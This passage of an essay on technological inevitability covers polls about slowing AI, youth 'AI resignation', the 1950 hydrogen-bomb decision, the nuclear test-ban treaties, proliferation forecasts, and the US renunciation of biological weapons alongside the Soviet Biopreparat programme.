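Information about a concrete harm had a clearer effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about the deceptive use of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among those who had read nothing on the subject, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats already supported a ban.

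GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment on race framing, which presents technology development as a contest between countries or firms that one side must win. Zhang and Dafoe published the experiment in 2019. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

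Only the Musk article clearly changed respondents' answers. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 per cent among those who read it. The call to stay ahead had little effect, and so did the Hawking article, which is puzzling because it carried the same warning. Since several effects were possible and only one was clear, that result may be partly due to chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of race framing, because even the control group had read that a race was under way. Zhang and Dafoe also found almost no correlation between wanting more military investment and wanting cooperation with China, and many respondents saw no conflict between the two.

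### What people want and what they expect

Most Americans have told pollsters for some years that they want AI to slow down. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development and 69 per cent supported a six-month pause, though the question about the pause included the arguments in its favour. In October 2025, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, while only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the earlier survey also found majority support for a pause.

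About half of the institute's respondents nevertheless expected advanced AI to be developed quickly and with minimal safeguards. If expecting an outcome were enough to make people like it, far more than 5 per cent would have been in favour. This makes it hard to believe that talk of inevitability has won the American public over. The result is still compatible with Kay and colleagues' finding that a forecast shifts ratings slightly, since opposition might have been even higher if fewer people had expected the technology.

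Most voters seem to support stricter AI rules even when pollsters ask them directly to weigh those rules against losing the lead to China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead went to China. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities supported stricter rules at home, keeping the lead, and slowing China down. However, a voter could reasonably support stricter rules but oppose a halt, which is a much stronger measure.

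In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43 per cent of respondents, with the share at 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30. Someone who believes China is ahead may doubt that it would ever hold back, and in an assurance game, enough doubt of that kind makes building the better choice. Pew did not ask whether respondents thought China would hold back, which is the belief that matters most for the theory.

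Pollsters have also neglected the plainest question, whether people think AI can be stopped. *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle*, from the news site Live Science, reports a poll that comes close. Of 1,787 readers, 46 per cent said that AI development must stop now and another 30 per cent wanted to delay it. These readers chose to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Most of those who left comments, a smaller and probably more vehement group, thought it was too late, a view that was not among the poll's reported answers. Even so, the comments are a reminder that a person can want something stopped and believe that it can't be.

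People may find it easier to oppose something when they can see that the outcome is undecided. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Energy costs and local disruption explain some of that opposition, and opposing a nearby building is different from opposing the technology inside it. But unlike AI in general, a planning proposal has a decision date and an authority that can reject it.

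People may also misjudge one another. If most citizens want a slowdown but each assumes that few others do, they may stay silent and so reinforce that impression. As in Granovetter's threshold model, they would be waiting for a movement to form when it already has enough potential members. To detect this, a survey would have to ask respondents what share of the public supports a pause and compare their guesses with the actual share. None of these polls reports that comparison. The gap between what people want and what they expect can't replace it, because someone may know that a majority agrees with them and still expect companies to get their way. Politicians may expect this too, as Senator Richard Blumenthal seemed to when he said of a pause, in a hearing quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), "I don't think it's going to happen."

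### Resignation among young people

Resignation differs from rationalization in that a resigned person still dislikes the outcome but no longer believes that anyone can change it. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) propose the term "AI resignation" for this condition among young people. They developed it from workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German pupils aged 15 to 18, who repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and little confidence that they could affect it. The concept extends older research on privacy, in which people who wanted to control their data had concluded that they couldn't.

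Siebold and colleagues trace the feeling as much to everyday experience as to what the pupils had heard about AI's future. The pupils used chatbots for schoolwork and worried about what this did to them; one said, "I think we're all just getting dumber." They set limits on their screen time, switched them off again, and blamed their own weakness rather than the companies' design. If they gave up the services, they risked being excluded by their friends. After enough failed attempts to cut back, a teenager might well believe that AI is unstoppable even if no executive had said so.

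That makes it hard to know how much the inevitability claims contribute. Siebold and colleagues argue that such claims and the technology's design together make young people passive, and that this passivity serves the companies' interests. Their article is conceptual. It doesn't estimate how many young people feel this way or compare these pupils with others who had not encountered the claims, and much of what the pupils described concerned phones and social media. A pupil who can't stop using TikTok has reason to doubt their own willpower, but might still vote for a law that restricts the app.

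## Nuclear weapons and the test bans

A few dozen officials, most of them bound to secrecy, decided whether the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, with little influence from public opinion. The government has since released much of what they wrote to one another, so historians can see who argued that the weapon was inevitable, who heard the argument and what happened afterwards. The people who made that argument won in 1950. Thirteen years later, a president who had publicly attacked this kind of fatalism signed a treaty that moved most nuclear testing underground.

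### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of 1945 worked by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its designers can enlarge the explosion by adding fuel. In October 1945 the physicist Edward Teller, its chief advocate, wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only delay it by some years. His claim was nearly unconditional, since it depended only on the physics. It had little effect for four years, and work on the Super continued at low priority.

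In September 1949, an American aircraft east of Kamchatka collected radioactive air from the first Soviet atomic test. *Making the H-Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) recounts that Teller took his case for the hydrogen bomb to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed an intensive effort to get the bomb before the Soviets did. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what to do.

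No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb, although the same report asked for more fissile material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use. The members gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but they objected that it would be useful mainly for killing civilians over hundreds of square miles. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

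Both groups answered the claim that the Russians would build the Super anyway. The majority thought it far from certain that the Russians would succeed within a decade, and said that an American programme would not deter them. It argued that if they used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect preparations for a test even without inspectors.

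The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that a unilateral American decision to hold back "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". The second statement is a plain rival claim, but Oppenheimer's committee had largely allowed for that possibility. The two groups disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to hold back alone. The scientists thought restraint was a tolerable risk even if Moscow cheated, while on the Chiefs' view it could be justified only by near certainty that Moscow would hold back too.

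Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds and that a Russian project might already be well along. The longest and best reply to the scientists was McMahon's, in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He asked why anyone should single out the Super for special objection if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how existing bombs could be an adequate answer to it if it could do far more. He also saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up. He had no evidence of a Soviet crash programme, but he argued that Americans could not dare to assume there was none, and warned that Stalin might have the weapon within two or three years.

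All this was aimed at unilateral renunciation, but negotiating with Moscow was another alternative to building the Super. Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman the divided views of the five atomic energy commissioners in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. Three of them, including Lilienthal, opposed building it for the time being. Even the other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, recommended first reopening talks with Moscow on international control through secret channels, and building the Super if the talks failed or looked hopeless. Truman's government never made such an approach to Moscow.

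Gordon Arneson, a State Department aide who drafted the recommendation to Truman, explained part of the reason in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He had spent two years at the United Nations listening to Soviet refusals and believed that international control had never had a chance. His superior, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, listened to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half and then asked how anyone could expect "a paranoid adversary to disarm by example". That was a fair objection to the majority's proposal, but it was not enough to rule out a negotiated one.

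Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. By Arneson's account, he asked his three advisers one question, "Can the Russians do this?", and when they agreed the Russians could, he said, "We'll go ahead." In Air & Space Forces Magazine's version, he added, "We have no choice." In an Oxford University Press account, he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", in a meeting that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes. None of these accounts describes much deliberation.

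Whether the Russians could build the bomb was an odd question on which to base the decision. In November the commissioners had unanimously told Truman that the Russians could probably develop it in about the time Americans would need, yet three of the five had advised against building it. Since both sides already agreed that the Russians probably could, a yes was a reason to build the bomb only for someone who assumed that the Russians would build whatever they could, and that the United States must then have it too.

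On paper, this is one of history's strongest cases of an inevitability claim shaping a decision. Trusted advisers put the claim to the president in writing, he acted within about ten weeks, and he cited the Soviet Union as his reason both privately and publicly. But Arneson believed that Truman had made up his mind before any of them advised him. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes Truman complaining that the military was "blitzing" him, though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. A few days after the meeting, according to the diary of his aide Eben Ayers, he told his staff that there had been no real decision to make, and that the country needed the bomb if only to bargain with the Russians. Congress was also pressing him, and a senator had already mentioned the secret weapon on television. The claim probably did less to change Truman's mind than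 to make it easy for him to skip an approach to Moscow, the one step that might have tested the claim.

The commitment also grew quickly. Truman's advisers had recommended only work towards a test, leaving production for later, and they asked whether even that would prejudge the larger decisions, in a passage of their paper quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the Atomic Energy Commission only to "continue its work", and promised that the work would go on until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. By early March he had secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

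### Whether the United States could have waited

The Soviet Union was already working towards a hydrogen bomb when Truman made his decision, so the prediction that Moscow would build one was not self-fulfilling. Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who wrote a history of the programme, cites a memorandum of September 1945 proposing that Soviet scientists use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms. In June 1948, according to sakharov.space, the physicist Igor Tamm began leading a group assigned to design a hydrogen bomb, and the young Andrei Sakharov was a member. Truman's decision may still have sped up the programme, because within weeks of his announcement the Soviet government ordered work on a full-scale device and the production of tritium, one of the fuels.

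Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), and at greater length in his book *The Advisors*, that the United States did not have to build the hydrogen bomb at once. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint entirely, and estimated when each country would then have tested a bomb of several megatons, equivalent to millions of tons of TNT.

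| | First American test | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **York's most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **York's worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York based his argument on a Soviet test in August 1953. The device got part of its energy from fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, and the United States had already tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons. In York's alternative worlds, American monitors detect the 1953 explosion and the United States begins a crash programme with better computers and more experimental data than it had in 1950. At worst, the two countries reach the Super within months of each other. York thought a few months would not have mattered much, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes far longer and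 the United States had more production capacity. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, had made a related point to Truman in 1949, that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

York's more hopeful scenario is weaker. In it, the Soviets are delayed because they neither learn from the American test of 1952 that a much more powerful design exists nor have its fallout to analyse. Soviet veterans later said that they had got nothing useful from the fallout because their methods were not yet good enough. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the speed with which the Soviets reached the crucial design as still unexplained, with only circumstantial evidence available. These doubts do not affect York's worst case, which already assumes that the Soviets succeed when they actually did.

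The Soviet Union was also further behind in the race for the hydrogen bomb than Americans long believed, which helps his case. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the gap between comparable designs at three years. The more familiar figure of ten months counts the 1953 Soviet device as a hydrogen bomb, but the paper classes it as a large boosted fission bomb.

Sakharov himself was much more pessimistic about restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or as stupidity, and pressed on either way. The historian David Holloway, whose book *Stalin and the Bomb* draws on Soviet documents and interviews, also doubts that American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint. His reason is what Amok Dispatch,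 summarising the book, calls Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

Sakharov and Holloway give strong evidence that Moscow would not have followed an American example of restraint. This does not contradict York, who assumed the same. The Joint Chiefs were probably right that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb, but that did not settle how the United States should respond, and York was probably right that it could have waited to see whether they did.

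York saw another possible benefit in delay. By the mid-1950s, Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors, might have considered the Super before either side had tested it. York thought the chance that they would have agreed to forgo it was well below half.

### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

The campaign against nuclear testing began after an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with a force of 15 megatons, far more than its designers expected. Fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists and parents began to worry about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that behaves like calcium and passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's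 bones. In St Louis, volunteers collected baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed.

Another essay in The New York Review of Books argues that strontium gave opponents of the arms race a more effective issue than the general prospect of catastrophe. People could want the fallout stopped without believing that disarmament was possible. Adlai Stevenson called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign, and Richard Nixon called any restriction "a fearful risk".

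In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The moratorium lasted almost three years, although France carried out its first tests during it. In July 1961, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that he was ending it. Only Sakharov objected openly. He said that new tests would gain little technically and would damage international security, but he then obeyed orders and helped prepare them. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. Opponents of a ban could now cite a rival that had prepared in secret and resumed testing when it chose.

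Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva could not agree on verification. Monitors could detect explosions in the air from a great distance, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake. Teller and others argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, which in theory might make it look up to 300 times smaller. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev was offering three.

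In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that too many people thought peace was impossible. He called this "a dangerous, defeatist belief" because it led to the conclusion that war was inevitable and that humanity was gripped by forces it could not control. He argued that people had made their own problems and could therefore solve them. He then announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a comprehensive test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again unless others did.

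Few political speeches attack an inevitability claim as directly as Kennedy's did. The speech did not produce the Moscow talks, which the governments had agreed to before he gave it, but it may have helped Khrushchev to trust him or to justify a deal to colleagues. Soviet newspapers printed it, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by a president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. By the time Kennedy spoke, both sides had unusually strong reasons to make a deal. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had frightened both leaders, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and each side had just finished a large series of tests.

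Leaving underground tests out of the ban mattered more, because it removed the need for inspectors. Eisenhower had suggested something similar in 1959, and Kennedy's negotiators had offered it in 1962, but the Soviets had refused both times. In Moscow, the three governments agreed in under two weeks on a text that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Teller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in August 1963 that ratifying the treaty would be an enormous mistake. He believed that the Soviets had learned things from their recent atmospheric tests that would help them build a missile defence, and that the treaty would stop Americans from catching up. He said that only explosions in the air could show how well radars and missile silos would survive a real attack. He also thought that a determined government might cheat, or prepare in secret and then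 resume testing, as Khrushchev had in 1961, and that campaigners exaggerated the danger from fallout. He had said in 1945 that nobody could prevent the hydrogen bomb, but he was now arguing that restraint would work on one side only and so would backfire. Hirschman's scheme treats this as a different objection from futility.

He was right that the treaty would prevent some experiments and that nobody could rule out another sudden Soviet resumption of testing. But no decisive Soviet missile defence appeared, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit such systems. American designers also found ways round the restriction. In 1971, in a deep shaft on an Alaskan island, they tested a warhead of about five megatons for a defensive missile.

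The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs had made their support conditional on a vigorous underground testing programme. The treaty therefore did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The average dose that people received from weapons fallout peaked in 1963 and then dropped steeply, even though France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date took place underground. Fear of fallout was strong enough to win a partial ban but too narrow to win a complete one. Support for the campaign disappeared quickly once people no longer feared for their milk, according to the essay in The New York Review of Books.

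AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that test bans probably also kept bombs from growing more powerful, since no country has set off a bigger explosion than the one in 1961. That may be true, but the total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked in 1960, before the treaty. As missiles became more accurate, commanders had less use for very large warheads.

### Forecasts of a nuclear crowd

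Many people in the early 1960s thought nuclear weapons were about to spread widely. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists in December 1960 that China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty, and used it to argue that even a risky agreement was better than none. Kennedy had said in a debate with Nixon two months earlier that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only one more country, China, had acquired one by then.

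Kennedy returned to the subject at a press conference in March 1963. He said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also spoke of a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. People often quote the numbers without the condition, which makes his warning look like a failed prediction.

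The private estimates of Kennedy's own government were lower. In a secret memorandum to him that February, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that about eight more countries might be able to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. McNamara thought a comprehensive test ban was necessary, but not sufficient, to keep the number small. In October 1964 American intelligence analysts gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build a bomb, but did not expect weapons to spread widely over the next decade. Kennedy may have been exaggerating to win support for a treaty, or he may have been citing the pessimistic end of an uncertain range.

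By 1975 six states had nuclear weapons, including Israel, which has never admitted to its arsenal, and India had exploded one device. Today nine countries have them. Moeed Yusuf, who reviewed half a century of forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread for the Brookings Institution in 2009, found that they had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. He blamed alarmism, misreadings of the intentions of governments close to building a bomb, and a failure to appreciate how many reasons those governments had to abstain. The forecasts look much better as predictions of which countries *could* build a bomb, since AI Impacts notes that far more countries have the ability than have the weapons.

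The warnings may have helped to prevent what they described, most obviously through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear materials, while the five that had tested weapons before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

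These events fit a self-defeating prophecy. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, some officials in Washington wondered whether the United States should accept the spread of nuclear weapons, or even encourage it among friends such as India and Japan. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to consider the matter. In January 1965 it reported that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. Others had used the same trend to argue for resignation, but the committee urged a much greater effort to stop the spread.

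But Johnson set the report aside at first, and the treaty advanced only after the United States abandoned a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviets had feared that the fleet would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. They may have cared more about keeping West Germany from getting its own bomb than about any estimate of how many countries would have weapons by 1975. The forecasts probably helped to keep presidents' attention on the subject, but a bargain about Germany influenced the treaty's timing at least as much.

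Even if the warnings helped produce the treaty, other factors may have held countries back. West Germany and Japan had American promises of protection, which they would have risked losing by building their own weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into giving up weapons work. A usable arsenal required reactors or enrichment plants, warheads, and missiles or aircraft, all of which competed with other military spending. Many governments that could have afforded an arsenal never wanted one. On this account, Kennedy's forecast would have been wrong even without a treaty, because he assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would want to.

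Security guarantees and cost only partly explain why countries went without nuclear weapons. Sweden, which was neutral and had no formal guarantee, spent years preparing to build a bomb but then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cost, public opposition and Sweden's work for disarmament all contributed to that decision. A government's beliefs about other countries also affect how much it thinks it needs a weapon. In the late 1960s some Australian ministers resisted the treaty partly because they feared being left without a bomb if their neighbours acquired one. A forecast of twenty nuclear powers could strengthen both that fear and the case for a treaty. Inspections made it safer for governments to abstain by giving them evidence that their neighbours were abstaining too. Protection and cost seem to better explain why many countries never started a weapons programme, while the treaty seems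 to better explain why so few of the rest later changed their minds.

### The comprehensive ban and the threat of new tests

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground, and more than 170 countries have ratified it. It is still not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had significant nuclear facilities at the time. Eight of those countries have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Of the eight, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

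The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. This rule protects each of them from being bound while a rival among the 44 is not, but it also gives each a veto. One of them is India, which opposed the treaty in 1996 because it set no timetable for disarmament. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small or muffled explosions, as Edward Teller had forty years earlier, and worried that ageing warheads would become unreliable without tests.

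Testing nearly stopped anyway. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. From then until the end of 2025, only North Korea is confirmed to have set off a nuclear explosion, six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's supporters can reasonably claim some credit, since testing has become an embarrassment. But the countries with the most experience of testing also have the least need for it. American laboratories now check their warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. A return to testing might help China more than the United States, because China has carried out far fewer tests.

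The halt in testing looks less secure than it did. In late October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to begin testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. That month, American officials accused China of secretly carrying out an explosive nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied.

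Whether China did so is a factual question, and the two governments have an unusually good way to answer most such questions. The test-ban organisation in Vienna runs some 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected North Korea's first test even though it yielded less than a kiloton. In the Chinese case they recorded only two very faint tremors, too weak for the organisation to identify the cause. The treaty would let its members send inspectors to the site, but it is not yet in force.

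## The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, which use living organisms to kill or disable people, animals or crops. He did so without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, even though his staff believed that virtually any industrial country could produce biological agents. President Truman, by contrast, had approved the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Russians could build one.

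Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme just as it had succeeded after 25 years of work. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an army stockpile of seven agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, which workers had loaded into bomblets and spray tanks.

### The case inside the administration

The review that led to the decision began because officials expected more criticism of chemical and biological weapons. The Vietnam War was already fuelling such criticism, and in March 1968 nerve gas from an army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a study in April 1969 for this reason.

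That October, the National Security Council staff concluded in a top secret summary that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not predict how many people an agent would infect, or confine it to the target. Infected people take days to fall ill, so retaliation in kind would come too late to achieve much. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

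The staff thought an enemy could secretly infect large numbers of Americans, and that the government could do little about it beyond public health measures and better warning devices. But they did not think this was a reason to keep American biological weapons, because the United States might never learn whom to retaliate against.

Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had insisted the United States needed chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union's. That argument is milder than the claim that nobody can stop germ warfare, and Nixon rejected it in the case of biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

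If Nixon was right, the country lost almost nothing by holding back alone. In the game described earlier, suppose the payoff for holding back alone is 2.5 rather than 0. Restraint then yields 2.5 + 1.5p and building yields 2 + p, so restraint is better at every value of p, and predictions about Soviet behaviour, true or false, could not have changed the best choice.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons makes this explanation more convincing. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records his order to keep them, both to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical warfare in Europe, and many of them thought that threatening to retaliate with chemical weapons had some military value. Nixon thus made opposite decisions about the two kinds of weapon on the same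 day, while facing the same rival. Soviet capabilities seem to have mattered only where Americans thought the weapon was useful.

Nixon also wanted the credit. Wampler recounts that the day after the announcement, Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

### The danger of inventing a cheap weapon

In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalls touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, as a government consultant in 1963. He asked why it was making anthrax spores, and a colonel said that they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop, because a rich country benefits when weapons of mass destruction are too expensive for anyone else. He imagined the opposite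 case, in which hydrogen bombs cost a dollar each.

In *Scientists consider and act on dangers* (The Harvard Crimson, 1966), Meselson warned that biological and chemical weapons were not yet cheap but would become so once somebody had done the pioneering work. His point was that American research could help create competitors, whereas the claim that rivals will build a weapon anyway assumes they already exist.

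Meselson made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he said that biological weapons were "useless and foolish" between nuclear powers, because a country under attack could launch all its missiles before anyone fell ill, but that they had real advantages for small, poor countries without nuclear weapons. When the committee's chairman, William Fulbright, suggested that a biological arsenal might strengthen deterrence, Meselson replied that stockpiling one would do more harm than good by stimulating interest in such weapons. He advised looking for a policy that was "proof against whatever other countries are doing".

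Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him papers on the subject, but it is hard to tell how much the argument about cheap weapons counted. In its summary, the National Security Council mentioned that biological agents are relatively inexpensive, but it based its recommendation on their lack of military use. Nixon's later decision on toxins suggests that appearances mattered too. In February 1970 he had to decide whether to give up these poisons, which living things make, including those that chemists could synthesise. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option open. Meselson discussed the military properties of toxins at length in his paper on them, but he says Kissinger later told him that the only section that had mattered to Nixon was the warning that keeping botulinum toxin would damage the president's credibility. Nixon renounced toxins regardless of how they were made.

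Some countries and groups pursued biological weapons even after the United States renounced them. Iraq and South Africa ran programmes in the 1980s, and in 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, using a harmless strain. No one can know whether more countries would have tried if the United States had kept improving its weapons.

Meselson also worried that warnings could spread the idea of biological weapons. He told Statecraft that the hardest step towards such a weapon is deciding to have one, and that press articles about the danger may do more harm than good. Conditional warnings did help to spread the idea in at least one case. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.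 Silence is also risky, because governments rarely restrict what nobody discusses. The scientists who publicly warned in 2024 against creating mirror bacteria accepted the risk of spreading the idea.

### A treaty without inspectors

Negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and Nixon chose the only option before him that would allow the United States to support it. The Soviet Union opposed the separation until 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

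Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They make the same promise about equipment designed to deliver them in war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited the use of biological weapons. The convention permits defensive work and does not ban research as such. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says that the Americans and Soviets removed both a ban on research and on-site verification from the British draft, though other historians say the draft never provided for such inspections.

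Checking compliance would have been difficult in any case. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, even from the inside, and a government can destroy its stocks and later grow new ones from a small sample. Moscow also resisted foreign inspectors on principle. A member of the convention that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

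Verification can reduce how much each side needs to trust the other, as in the assurance game above, but the Americans thought they needed hardly any trust. They had already given up biological weapons for their own reasons, so they believed they would lose little by signing a treaty without inspectors. The treaty was therefore a poor model for any technology that a country would be afraid to give up alone.

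### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, it began a much larger programme that used the new techniques of genetic engineering, and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. Biopreparat tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics, and built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce anthrax by the ton in wartime. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In Meselson's words, the Soviet Union "even expanded its program" after the convention made it illegal.

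In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists, including Meselson, found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

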